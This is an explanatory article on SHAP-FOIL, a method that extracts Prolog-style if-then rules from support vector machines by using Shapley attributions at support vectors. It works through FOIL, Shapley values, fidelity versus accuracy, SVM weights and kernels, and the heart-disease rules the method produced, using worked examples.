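# Extracting symbolic rules from Shapley attributions at influential training points

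## What does it mean to explain a classifier with rules?

Rule extraction is the task of describing a trained classifier by if-then rules that a person can read. A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a few classes, and a feature is one of the quantities that make up the input, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. People want rules because many accurate classifiers combine their features through formulas that are too complicated to follow. One family of methods starts from the training examples that most influence the classifier's decisions, identifies the features that drive the output at those examples, and writes them as rules. The main example is SHAP-FOIL, which Shakerin and Gupta designed for support vector machines (SVMs) in *White-box Induction From SVM Models* (2020). An SVM is a classifier that computes every decision from a small subset of its training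 points.

Shakerin and Gupta tried it on a standard medical data set. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) holds records of 303 patients with 13 features each, and the usual task is to tell patients with heart disease from patients without it. SHAP-FOIL produced six rules, of which this is the first:

```
heart_disease(X) :- thallium_test(X,7),
                    chest_pain(X,4),
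                    exercise_induced_angina(X).
```

The notation comes from Prolog, a logic programming language. The symbol `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and X stands for any patient. So a patient has heart disease if the thallium test (a scan of blood flow to the heart) gave result 7, the chest pain is type 4, and exercise brings on angina. Result 7 means a reversible defect, and type 4 means "asymptomatic".

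Each condition to the right of the `:-` is a literal. A clause is one if-then rule, made up of a conclusion and a list of literals, and it covers a patient who meets all of those literals. Literals can also be numerical; for example, the fourth clause of the program requires an age between 35 and 52. A rule set is a collection of clauses, and the conclusion follows if at least one of them covers the patient. All six clauses here conclude "heart disease", so a patient covered by none of them counts as healthy.

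The second clause contains the literal `not major_vessels(X,0)`. Here `not` means negation as failure, so the literal holds whenever the program cannot derive `major_vessels(X,0)` from the facts it has. The documentation of *heart*, a packaged copy of the data, describes the feature as the number of major vessels, from 0 to 3, that fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging) shows coloured. For a complete record, the literal therefore means "at least one coloured vessel". The literal also holds for a patient whose count is missing, even though there is no evidence about the vessels. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2019) also uses negation as failure to state exceptions, as in "a bird flies unless the program can show that it is a penguin". SHAP-FOIL splits a categorical feature into several yes/no features before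 training, and uses `not` only to mark a "no".

### How FOIL builds a rule set

The "FOIL" in SHAP-FOIL is an older algorithm that learns clauses directly from labelled data, without a classifier in between. *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations* (Quinlan, 1990) introduced FOIL, which uses sequential covering. It learns one clause, removes the examples that clause covers, and then learns the next.

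Suppose the target is "heart disease", so patients with the disease are positive examples and the rest are negative. FOIL begins with a clause that has no conditions and so covers everyone. It scores every literal it could add, adds the best one, and discards the examples that fail the new condition. It repeats this until the clause covers no negative examples or is good enough under a stopping rule. Then it removes the positive examples that the clause covers and starts again from an empty clause, until no positive examples remain.

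The score is information gain. For a candidate literal L and a partly built clause R, it is

$$\text{gain}(L,R)=t\,\bigl[\log_2 q_1-\log_2 q_0\bigr]$$

where q₀ is the share of positives among the examples that R covers, q₁ is the same share once R includes L, and t is the number of positive examples that R covers both with and without L. The bracket measures how much purer the covered group has become. Multiplying by t rewards literals that keep many positives.

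One of Quinlan's calculations shows how FOIL balances keeping positives against excluding negatives. The task was to define which nodes of a small network can reach which others, and at one point the unfinished clause covered 18 positive and 54 negative combinations of nodes. A quarter of them were positive, and log₂(1/4) is −2. One candidate literal left ten positives and no negatives, for a gain of 10 × (0 + 2) = 20. Another left six positives and no negatives, for a gain of 12, so FOIL chose the first. By the same formula, a literal that kept all 18 positives but also 18 negatives would have gained 18 × (−1 + 2) = 18, slightly less than the first.

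FOIL commits to each literal as it adds it, and Quinlan constructed a small case where this fails. There are four objects, and only objects 1 and 2 are positive. Three relations, A, B and C, each attach a mark, t or f, to every object. Adding any one of them to the empty clause only looks up the mark and excludes no objects, so all three literals have the same gain. Only B gives t to both positives and f to both negatives, but this doesn't show until a second literal tests the mark. FOIL takes A because it comes first, and no literal added after that can fix the clause. FOIL does check each finished clause for literals it can drop, but dropping a literal doesn't bring back the alternatives it passed over.

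Shakerin and Gupta add that every literal shrinks the pool of examples used to choose the next one, and in a small pool an irrelevant condition is more likely to separate the classes by chance. In their two-feature example, three clauses would cover the data neatly, but greedy search produces four that cut across the real groups. They also argue that in noisy data such algorithms keep clauses pure by covering fewer examples with each, which makes the rule set long. A more important objection for explanation comes from *Efficient Learning of Large Sets of Locally Optimal Classification Rules*, which argues that a rule chosen for covering many examples may not be the best explanation of each one.

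### The Shapley value

SHAP-FOIL keeps FOIL's loop of learning a clause and removing the examples it covers, but it chooses literals using attributions from a trained model instead of information gain. An attribution assigns each feature a number that measures how far the feature moved the model's output on one input. SHAP-FOIL uses Shapley values as its attributions and gets them from SHAP, a family of methods and a software package for computing or estimating these values.

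The Shapley value comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it through a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. To pay one employee fairly, take the extra profit that the employee brings to each possible group of colleagues, and average. For a model, the features take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit. The Shapley value of feature i is

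$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here D is the set of all features, and S ranges over every subset of D that excludes i. The value function v defines the model's output when only some features are known. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction weights that contribution by the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are placed in random order.

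Two features are few enough to do by hand. Let a be 1 if the thallium result is 7 and 0 otherwise, let b be 1 if the chest pain is of type 4 and 0 otherwise, and let an invented risk score be f(a, b) = 2a + b + 4ab. A patient with a = 1 and b = 1 scores 7. To get a value function, set any unknown feature to 0, a choice that stands in for what SHAP calls background data. Then:

- v(no features) = 0
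- v(a alone) = 2
- v(b alone) = 1
- v(both) = 7

With two features, each weight is 1/2. Feature a adds 2 when it comes first and 7 − 1 = 6 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is (2 + 6)/2 = 4. Feature b adds 1 when it comes first and 7 − 2 = 5 when it comes second, so its value is 3. The two values sum to 7, the difference between the patient's actual score and the score with nothing known. Shapley values always sum to this difference. Each feature receives half of the term 4ab, which contributes only when both features are present.

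That split shows how an attribution differs from a rule. The value of 4 for the thallium result applies only to this patient. Another patient with the same result but a different type of chest pain scores 2, which can't be worked out from the pair (4, 3). Any method that turns attributions into clauses has to generalize from "these features mattered here" to "whoever has these values gets this class", and the Shapley formula doesn't do that.

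The other difficulty is that exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. The sum runs over subsets of the features, and 13 features already have 8,192 subsets, so software usually estimates the values or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Once the rules exist, there are two things to compare them with. Accuracy is the share of cases on which the rules match the true labels. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the rules match the model's predictions, right or wrong. Four invented patients are enough to separate them:

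| Patient | True label | Model's prediction | Rule set P | Rule set Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disease | disease | disease | disease |
| 2 | healthy | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 3 | disease | healthy | disease | healthy |
| 4 | healthy | disease | healthy | disease |

Rule set P has an accuracy of 4/4 and a fidelity of 2/4, while rule set Q has an accuracy of 2/4 and a fidelity of 4/4. A clinic would rather diagnose with P, but anyone who wants to know how the model behaves needs Q, because P doesn't show that the model fails on patients 3 and 4.

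Where a classifier is wrong, rules extracted from it can be accurate only by departing from its predictions, which lowers their fidelity. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and proposes resolving it by deciding what the rules are for. Fidelity doesn't matter if the aim is a readable, accurate classifier and the original model is only a tool for building it. If the aim is to understand the model, the rules should be judged by fidelity and not accuracy. Rules that are more accurate than the model are then a bad sign, since they cannot describe how it works.

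On cases that the model gets right, matching the model and matching the label are the same thing. Fidelity (how often the rules match the model) and accuracy (how often they match the label) can therefore differ by at most the model's error rate, so for a very accurate model either score approximates the other. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* approximates neural networks with decision trees, which are branching sequences of tests. On heart-disease data, the networks were only 84.5% accurate, and the trees had an accuracy of 81.8% and a fidelity of 94.1%. On a set of DNA sequences, the trees had a higher accuracy, 87.6%, but a lower fidelity, 85.7%, so accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the DNA trees were the closer copies.

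Rules must have high fidelity to describe a model, but fidelity depends on which cases are compared. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation as a model of low complexity that approximates the black box with high fidelity on a given region of the inputs. Rules can also reproduce a model's predictions while using different features. In *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues compared 12 ways of turning a random forest (a classifier or predictor that pools many decision trees) into something readable, on 11 simulated settings and 67 benchmark data sets. For classification, the method with the best overall benchmark results was not the one that came closest to the forest's own use of variables in the simulations. They conclude that similar predictions alone are not enough to explain a forest.

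### What the extractor can see

Extraction methods also differ in how much of the model they use. Pedagogical extractors, such as Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, learn rules only from the model's outputs on the inputs they feed it. TREPAN labels the training examples with the network's predictions, and when a branch of its tree has too few examples, it generates new ones and labels them the same way. It uses at least 1,000 examples to choose each test, which addresses FOIL's problem of the shrinking pool. Because TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, it could be applied to almost any classifier.

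Decompositional extractors use the model's internals. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) works backwards from the output of a neural network. It first learns rules that link the activity of the last hidden layer to the class, then rules that link the layer before to the conditions in those rules, and so on down to the input features. The resulting program describes intermediate steps that querying the model could not reveal. However, such a method works only on models with the internal structure it was designed for.

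SHAP-FOIL draws on both sources. Finding the influential training points requires the SVM's internal weights, whereas Shapley values can be estimated by querying alone. The method as a whole has three steps:

1. Pick an influential training point, that is, a training example that contributes strongly to the model's output on other inputs. In an SVM these are the support vectors, and SHAP-FOIL begins with the one that has the most training cases attached to it by similarity.
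2. Rank the features at that point by their Shapley values.
3. Write a clause by adding literals in that order, keep it if it is accurate enough, remove the cases it covers, and move on to the next influential point.

Shakerin and Gupta explicitly assume that if certain feature values explain the decision at a support vector, they also explain the decision at the points most similar to it. This assumption justifies moving from a single point to a general clause.

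## Which training points count as influential?

The output of an SVM is a weighted sum over some of its training points, so the weights are a natural way to identify the influential ones. The training points are x₁, …, x_m with labels y_i, where +1 means disease and −1 means healthy. The trained SVM gives every input x a decision value f(x) and predicts disease if f(x) is positive. In the linear version, f(x) = w·x + b, where the vector w holds one weight per feature and b is an offset. The class boundary is where f(x) = 0. The margin is the strip between f(x) = −1 and f(x) = 1, and its width is 2/‖w‖.

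Training looks for a wide margin that few points violate:

$$\min_{w,b,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1-\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i\ge 0$$

The slack ξ_i measures how far point i falls short of its class's edge of the margin. A small ‖w‖ means a wide margin. The user-chosen constant C sets the penalty for slack.

An equivalent form of the problem, the dual, has one weight α_i for each training point instead of one for each feature:

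$$\max_{\alpha}\ \sum_i\alpha_i-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j y_i y_j K(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C,\ \ \sum_i\alpha_i y_i=0$$

K is the kernel, a function of two inputs that takes the place of their dot product. With the dot product itself the boundary is flat, and with other kernels it can curve. A popular choice is the Gaussian or radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K(x_i, x) = exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The solution gives the decision function

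$$f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i K(x_i,x)+b$$

Any training point with a weight of zero drops out of this sum. The points that remain are the support vectors.

### Three cases for the weight

Take a patient on the correct side of the boundary, well beyond the edge of the margin. This patient has no slack, and a small shift of the boundary wouldn't create any. The patient therefore plays no part in fixing the best solution and gets a weight of zero. If the classes separate reasonably well, most patients are like this. The full set of cases, with the names that *Incremental and Decremental Learning for Linear SVMs* (2007) uses, is:

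| Position of the training point | Condition | Weight | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the margin, on the correct side | y_i f(x_i) > 1 | 0 | reserve vector |
| On the edge of the margin | y_i f(x_i) = 1 | usually between 0 and C | margin vector |
| Inside the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary | y_i f(x_i) < 1 | C | error vector |

Despite its name, an error vector may be on the correct side of the SVM's decision boundary, as Cauwenberghs and Poggio point out in *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*. For example, a patient with the disease and a decision value of 0.3 is on the correct side but still inside the margin.

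A small invented example shows all three cases. A healthy patient has the value −1 on some measurement, and two patients with the disease have the values 1 and 3. With a linear kernel and C = 1, training gives f(x) = x. The patients at −1 and 1 sit on the edges of the margin, and the patient at 3 lies well past the edge. Now add a patient with the value 2 whom someone has wrongly recorded as healthy. The solution becomes f(x) = 0.5x − 0.5, with these weights:

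| Patient | Recorded label | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | healthy | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | disease | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | disease | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2 | healthy (wrong) | – | 1 |

The mislabelled patient gets the largest weight that C allows. So does the patient at 1, whose label is correct but who now lies exactly on the boundary. The two patients whom the SVM fits well get little more than a third as much.

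So the largest weights go to the points that the SVM fits worst, and in real data many of those are noise. *Active cleaning of label noise* (2016) reports that about 99% of the mislabelled examples in two character-recognition data sets became support vectors when ordinary two-class SVMs were trained on them. Support vectors are therefore a good place to look for labelling errors, but most of them may still be correctly labelled, because correctly labelled borderline cases become support vectors too. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) describes an experiment that added wrong labels to two data sets. As the noise rose, the standard SVM kept noticeably more support vectors, while two variants that limit the penalty for any one point kept the number low.

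Such points also move the boundary. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) attributes this to the standard SVM's penalty, which keeps growing the further a point lies on the wrong side. SHAP-FOIL partly guards against this by building clauses only from support vectors that the SVM classifies correctly, but borderline points with the maximum weight can still pass this check.

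### The similarity score

To decide which support vector accounts for a given case, Shakerin and Gupta define a similarity score:

$$\text{sim}_i(x)=\alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)$$

This is the term that support vector i adds to f(x). SHAP-FOIL attaches each training case to the support vector with the highest score.

Suppose A and B are positive support vectors. A has a weight of 1.0 and a kernel value of 0.5 at x, and B has a weight of 0.5 and a kernel value of 0.9. Their scores are 0.50 and 0.45, so SHAP-FOIL credits x to A, even though B is nearer. If the kernel is RBF, A is about two and a half times as far from x as B is.

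This matters for the rules because SHAP-FOIL applies the explanation at A to the cases most similar to A. That is plausible if "similar" means having similar feature values, but a large α doesn't make x's feature values any closer to A's. If A has a large weight because it is an error vector, x is assigned to a badly fitted point instead of a closer, more typical one.

Crediting x to a single support vector also discards the rest of the sum. A and B push x towards "disease" almost equally hard, and a slightly different choice of C could reverse their order. Suppose there is also a negative support vector with a weight of 1.0 and a kernel value of 0.6. Its score of −0.60 is larger in magnitude than A's or B's, but SHAP-FOIL still picks A. Shakerin and Gupta write that the support vector with the highest score contributes most to the prediction at x. This holds for the push towards the positive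 class, but when the SVM declares a patient healthy, the prediction may rest mainly on negative terms. They list adding dissimilarity to support vectors of the opposite class as future work.

### Contribution to the output and the effect of deletion

Shakerin and Gupta call support vectors the most influential data points and describe their influence as proportional to α. This is correct for the terms in the sum when the kernel values are equal. But influence can also mean how the predictions would change if the point had not been in the training set, which is how Koh and Liang (2017) define it in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

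The two meanings agree for points with zero weight. *Efficient Machine Unlearning by Model Splitting and Core Sample Selection* (Egger, Bitar and Urbanke, 2025) proves that deleting any number of these points and retraining a linear SVM gives the same model. The old solution is still available after the deletion. If the smaller problem had a better one, adding the deleted points back with zero weight would also give a better solution to the original problem, which is impossible because the old solution was optimal. The argument does not require a linear kernel.

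Removing a support vector, by contrast, forces at least some of the other weights to change. The dual requires Σα_i y_i = 0, so the total weights on the positive and negative sides must be equal, and removing one support vector breaks that equality.

The first three patients of the example, without the mislabelled one, show how much difference this makes. If the patient at 1 is deleted and the model is retrained, the patient at 3, who had no weight, is then on the edge of the margin with a weight of 0.125. The weight of the patient at −1 falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and f(x) changes from x to 0.5x − 0.5. The table compares the deleted patient's term with the actual effect of the deletion.

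| Input x | Term of the patient at 1 | f(x) before deletion | f(x) after retraining | Fall in f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The second and last columns differ, so the term does not measure the effect of deletion. The patient contributes nothing to the output at 0, yet deleting the patient and retraining changes that output by 0.5. At −1, the patient contributes −0.5, but the output is the same after retraining. Deleting the patient at 3, who has zero weight, has no effect, but only as long as the patient at 1 remains.

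Cauwenberghs and Poggio showed how to track this readjustment exactly. Their procedure lowers the unwanted point's weight to zero in steps, adjusting b and the weights of the margin vectors at each step so that every other point still satisfies the optimality conditions. Points can change category during this process. For example, a margin vector whose weight reaches zero becomes a reserve vector, and a reserve vector that the moving margin touches can become a margin vector.

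There is also a formula for the effect at the deleted point itself. Chapelle and Vapnik, in *Model Selection for Support Vector Machines*, show that if the other support vectors keep their categories, then deleting support vector p changes the output there by

$$y_p\,[f(x_p)-f^{(-p)}(x_p)]=\alpha_p S_p^2$$

where f^(−p) is the decision function after retraining without p. The span S_p is the distance from x_p to the nearest point that certain weighted combinations of the other margin vectors can reach, in the space that the kernel defines. It measures how poorly the others can stand in for p. By comparison, the size of p's own term at x_p is α_p K(x_p, x_p), which for an RBF kernel is just α_p.

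A support vector's weight matters, but its span can reverse the ranking by weight. A support vector with a weight of 1.0 and a squared span of 0.04 has an effect of 0.04, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a squared span of 0.5 has an effect of 0.10. If two identical patients both sit on the edge of the margin with positive weights, and C is large enough for one to take on the other's weight, then each has a span of zero and deleting either one changes nothing.

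Chapelle and Vapnik acknowledge that the condition on the other support vectors usually fails. It fails in the three-patient example, where the patient at 3 becomes a support vector. However, they report that few points violate it compared with the number of support vectors. On handwritten digits and breast-cancer data, the test error they predicted from the formula was almost identical to the actual test error.

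Egger and colleagues tested how well an SVM performs without the training points that most often become support vectors. They used a neural network to turn 60,000 images of clothing into features, trained a linear SVM on those features, and repeated this 100 times to see which images most often became support vectors. Then they kept the network fixed and retrained the SVM without the top 10,000 images. Average test accuracy went from 89.7% to 89.6%, so the remaining images supported a boundary that was nearly as good. However, individual outputs may have changed more than this average did, and the network itself had still learned from the deleted images.

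SHAP-FOIL's rules are supposed to describe a trained SVM, so a training point's contribution to the sum the SVM computes is more relevant than the effect of leaving that point out of training. The contributions don't show which patients' removal from the training data would have changed the SVM. Finding those patients requires retraining the SVM or estimating the result with a method such as Koh and Liang's influence functions.

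### Distant support vectors and the choice of kernel

Shakerin and Gupta also argue, based on the formula for the RBF kernel, that only the support vectors close to an input matter for its classification, because the kernel value of a dissimilar one is close to 0. *Operators for transforming kernels into quasi-local kernels that improve SVM accuracy* (Segata and Blanzieri, 2009) calls a kernel local if its value approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the input as the input moves far from the training point. Of the four common kernels the paper covers, only RBF is local. The linear, polynomial and sigmoid kernels are global, meaning distant points still affect the result.

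The argument also has some experimental support for the RBF kernel under the stricter definition of influence. Koh and Liang trained an RBF SVM to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each, and estimated how much each training image affected the prediction on one test image. Training images far from the test image, measured by raw pixels, had almost no influence.

The distance at which a support vector becomes negligible depends on γ, however. One setting that Segata and Blanzieri consider reasonable is γ = 1/(2 × median²), where the median is the median distance between training points. Two points at that distance then have a kernel value of e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. Half of all pairs are closer than that, so most support vectors are far from negligible for a typical input. At three times the median distance, the value is about 0.01. Small terms can also add up, since a hundred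 support vectors with a score of 0.01 each contribute more in total than A and B together.

For polynomial kernels the argument fails altogether. With K(x_i, x) = (x_i·x + 1)² and a support vector whose single feature has the value 1, the kernel value is 4 at an identical patient, 121 at a patient with the value 10, and 81 at one with the value −10. Both distant patients would therefore score as much more similar to the support vector than its duplicate. If all input vectors had the same length, a larger dot product would mean a smaller distance, and the kernel would rank points by closeness as long as x_i·x + 1 stayed positive. Even then, the values for distant points wouldn't have to be near 0.

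Shakerin and Gupta report SVM results for eight data sets and used polynomial kernels on three of them: breast cancer, kidney disease and heart disease. With a polynomial kernel, distant support vectors can affect a decision as much as near ones, or more. This applies to the SVM from which they extracted their six heart-disease rules.

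## How do attributions at those points become rules?

SHAP-FOIL builds at most one clause from each influential training point. The Shapley values at a support vector determine which features go into its clause, and the training cases assigned to that support vector determine the numerical ranges. Shakerin and Gupta give the algorithm as pseudocode with four inputs:

- D, the training cases with their labels
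- a matrix of Shapley values, with one row for each training case and one column for each feature
- Θ, the score that a clause must reach to enter the rule set
- S, the support vectors that have a positive label and that the SVM also classifies as positive

The algorithm uses only the matrix rows that belong to S, so there is no need to compute Shapley values for the other cases. In plain words, it runs like this:

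```
while S is not empty:
    assign each case left in D to its most similar support vector in S
    let s be the support vector with the most cases
    start a clause that has no conditions
    add literals to it in the order of the Shapley values at s
    if the clause scores at least Θ:
        add it to the rule set
        remove the cases it covers from D
    remove s from S
```

### One pass through the loop

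The assignment step gives each case to the support vector in S with the highest similarity score, α_i y_i K(x_i, x). When SHAP-FOIL removes a support vector from S, each leftover case moves to the remaining support vector that scores highest for it. Because there is no minimum score, the case may barely resemble its new support vector. On the last pass, a single support vector receives every case that is left.

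SHAP-FOIL then picks the support vector with the most cases, in order to find the more inclusive rules first. It starts with a clause that covers everyone and goes through the features in the order of their Shapley values at that support vector. Each feature becomes a literal in one of two ways:

- A yes/no feature keeps the value it has at the support vector. If that patient had thallium result 7, the literal is `thallium_test(X,7)`. If the patient's chest pain was not of type 4, the literal is `not chest_pain(X,4)`.
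- A numerical feature becomes an interval, which runs from the smallest to the largest value among the cases assigned to the support vector. Most algorithms of this kind need the user to divide numerical features into ranges beforehand, but SHAP-FOIL doesn't.

An interval contains all the values used to build it, so a numerical literal never excludes an assigned case. A yes/no literal can exclude many of them, because it repeats the support vector's value, which other patients in the group may not share. Adding features in Shapley order therefore doesn't guarantee maximum coverage, contrary to what Shakerin and Gupta write. Few assigned patients may share the support vector's value for the top-ranked feature.

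The pseudocode doesn't specify when to stop adding literals. In their discussion of the results, Shakerin and Gupta explain that SHAP-FOIL stops once the clause's purity, the share of positives among the cases it covers, reaches Θ. If the features run out first, the clause fails.

At the end of each pass, SHAP-FOIL removes the support vector from S, whether or not its clause passed. S is finite and nothing is put back, so the algorithm must stop. With 40 support vectors in S, it makes exactly 40 passes and produces at most 40 clauses. It can still finish with many diseased patients uncovered, and the rule set then classifies them as healthy.

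### A clause with numbers

An invented training set has 30 patients with heart disease and 30 without. The support vector with the most cases has eight, all patients with the disease, including itself. Its top-ranked feature is ST depression, which measures how far one segment of the heart's electrical trace drops during exercise compared with rest. Its second is maximum heart rate. Among the eight patients, ST depression ranges from 1.2 to 3.1 and maximum heart rate from 112 to 144.

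Let Θ be 0.85. Shakerin and Gupta don't report their value, but 0.85 has a precedent. When Quinlan's FOIL can add no more literals to an imperfect clause, it keeps the clause if it is at least 85% accurate.

| Conditions in the clause | Diseased patients covered | Healthy patients covered | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30 | 30 | 0.50 |
| ST depression 1.2–3.1 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| ST depression 1.2–3.1, heart rate 112–144 | 8 | 1 | 0.89 |

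The first literal isn't enough, because four healthy patients also have an ST depression in that range. Their maximum heart rates are 128, 158, 165 and 172, so the second literal excludes all but one of them. The clause now passes:

```
heart_disease(X) :- oldpeak(X,F1), 1.2 =< F1, F1 =< 3.1,
                    maximum_heart_rate_achieved(X,F2),
                    112 =< F2, F2 =< 144.
```

`oldpeak` is the data set's name for ST depression. SHAP-FOIL adds the clause to the rule set, removes the covered patients and the support vector, and reassigns the remaining patients.

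FOIL might have produced a shorter clause. Suppose the patient at 128 is the only healthy one in the data set with a maximum heart rate between 112 and 144. Then the heart-rate literal passes on its own, and FOIL's final check for unneeded literals would drop ST depression. SHAP-FOIL's pseudocode has no such check, so it keeps ST depression. That is arguably better for explaining the SVM, since ST depression was the feature that mattered most at this support vector.

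Stopping at Θ also excludes any feature ranked third or lower from this clause, even if its Shapley value was almost as large as the second-ranked feature's. A feature's absence from a clause is therefore weak evidence that the SVM ignored it.

A related problem arises where training cases are scarce. If few healthy patients lie near the support vector, a clause can reach Θ after one literal even though the SVM would classify much of the region it covers as healthy. Shakerin and Gupta acknowledge that SHAP-FOIL usually stops too early in such regions. They suggest generating synthetic cases and labeling them with the SVM, much as TREPAN does with a neural network.

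### How one patient can stretch an interval

The smallest and largest values in a group are the most sensitive to outliers. If the same support vector had a ninth diseased patient, with an ST depression of 2.1 and a maximum heart rate of 170, the heart-rate interval would grow from 112–144 to 112–170 and include the healthy patients at 158 and 165 again. The clause would then cover nine diseased and three healthy patients, so its purity would be 0.75 and it would fail. This would happen whether the ninth patient had an unusual case of the disease or was healthy but mislabeled.

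An interval that left out the ninth patient would still cover eight diseased patients and one healthy one, but SHAP-FOIL discards both the clause and the support vector. All nine patients must then be covered using another support vector. With a Θ of 0.7, the clause would have passed, but a single patient would have set its upper limit.

The assignment step makes such outliers more likely. A support vector with a large weight is assigned even distant cases, and after each removal from S, the remaining cases go to support vectors less similar to them.

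A support vector can fall outside its own interval. Suppose support vectors A and B have the values 0 and 1 on a single feature, with weights of 1.0 and 0.2, and an RBF kernel gives 0.5 for points a distance of 1 apart. At B, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.2, so SHAP-FOIL assigns B to A. But B has the higher score for three patients at 1.8, 2 and 2.4, who are much further from A. B therefore has three cases and A has two (A and B), so SHAP-FOIL starts with B. The interval runs from 1.8 to 2.4, which excludes B's own value of 1. Shakerin and Gupta describe each clause as covering the support vector and the points most similar to it, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee that a clause covers its support vector.

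The endpoints can instead come from the model. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) does this for classifiers of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For each recording, the method selects the features whose absolute SHAP values exceed a cutoff. It then changes those features' values and accepts an interval only if every altered version of the recording gets exactly the same predicted labels. The widest such interval becomes the rule.

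An endpoint found this way depends on where the predictions change. In SHAP-FOIL, the endpoints depend on which patients are in the group, and the SVM affects them only through how cases are assigned. Altering one recording doesn't show that the rule holds for others, so *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* also measures each rule's confidence, the share of recordings covered by the rule that have the same predictions as the original.

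### When the first clause is too wide

A clause with two intervals describes a rectangle. On the two-feature data where greedy search needed four clauses, SHAP-FOIL produced three rectangles for the red class. One of them requires the first feature to lie between 12.02 and 17.97 and the second between 12.25 and 16.1.

SHAP-FOIL sets each feature's interval separately, so the resulting rectangle can include combinations of values that no assigned case has. Suppose two groups of positives are assigned to a support vector, one with both features between 1 and 2 and the other with both between 8 and 9. Each interval then runs from 1 to 9, and any negatives around the point (5, 5) fall inside the rectangle even though they are far from both groups.

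Shakerin and Gupta's Example 3 shows how the algorithm deals with a rectangle that is too wide. It goes through three passes:

1. Support vector 3 attracts most of the cases. Both features contribute to the SVM's decision there, so both go into the clause, but the rectangle covers many negatives. SHAP-FOIL discards the clause and removes support vector 3.
2. After reassignment, support vector 8 has the most cases. Its rectangle is accurate, so the clause enters the rule set and SHAP-FOIL removes the cases it covers.
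3. Support vector 2 attracts the rest of the cases and also gives an accurate clause.

In this example, removing one support vector splits a large region into two smaller ones that rectangles fit better. The split depends on where the other support vectors are. If all the cases of support vector 3 had gone to just one of them, the result would have been the same rectangle, which would have failed in the same way.

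SHAP-FOIL also tries each support vector only once. Support vector 3 might have produced a good clause after the second pass, when fewer cases were left to widen its intervals, but by then it was no longer in S. Retrying failed support vectors could improve coverage, but the algorithm would then need another way to guarantee that it stops.

### The heart-disease program

On the real heart-disease data, SHAP-FOIL produced these six clauses:

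| Clause | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 | thallium result 7; type 4 chest pain; angina during exercise |
| 2 | maximum heart rate 106–154; at least one coloured vessel; ST depression 1–4 |
| 3 | at least one coloured vessel; thallium result 7; type 4 chest pain |
| 4 | thallium result 7; age 35–52; type 4 chest pain |
| 5 | maximum heart rate 120–147; angina during exercise; type 4 chest pain |
| 6 | at least one coloured vessel; type 4 chest pain; male |

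Each range includes its endpoints. Clause 2 predicts disease for a patient with at least one coloured vessel, a maximum heart rate from 106 to 154, and an ST depression from 1 to 4. Clause 4 predicts disease for a patient aged 35 to 52 with thallium result 7 and type 4 chest pain.

Together, clauses 1, 3 and 4 predict disease for anyone with thallium result 7 and type 4 chest pain who also has exercise angina, has a coloured vessel or is aged between 35 and 52. The whole program uses eight of the 13 features.

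Only clause 4 covers a woman of 52 with thallium result 7 and type 4 chest pain, but no exercise angina and no coloured vessels. When she turns 53, no clause covers her, so the program classifies her as healthy. This change has no obvious medical reason. The algorithm set the cutoff at 52 because that was the age of the oldest patient in the group behind the clause. The SVM's output changes smoothly with age, so one more year could reverse its prediction only if she was already very close to the boundary.

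Because the SVM behind this program has a polynomial kernel, the groups used to set the ranges for age, heart rate and ST depression may also contain patients who have little in common.

The later clauses are also harder to interpret than they look. If the clauses are listed in the order they were learned, SHAP-FOIL had removed the patients covered by clause 1 before it tested clause 3. Clause 3 therefore had to reach Θ only on patients without exercise angina, and its purity among all the patients it describes could differ. Fürnkranz and Flach note in *An Analysis of Rule Evaluation Metrics* that, in general, a rule's precision, their term for purity, depends on which examples the earlier rules have removed.

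All six clauses also have exactly three conditions. This could be a coincidence of stopping at Θ, or it could come from a fixed limit on clause length. Shakerin and Gupta include a maximum length in their summary of FOIL but mention none for SHAP-FOIL.

### What the paper leaves unclear

Reimplementing SHAP-FOIL from the paper requires several choices that affect the rules, including whether to assign healthy patients to support vectors. The pseudocode assigns every case in D, and D must contain healthy patients, or the test against Θ would be meaningless. But S contains only positive support vectors, so each healthy patient would be assigned to a support vector for the disease. A support vector could then come first because many healthy patients are assigned to it.

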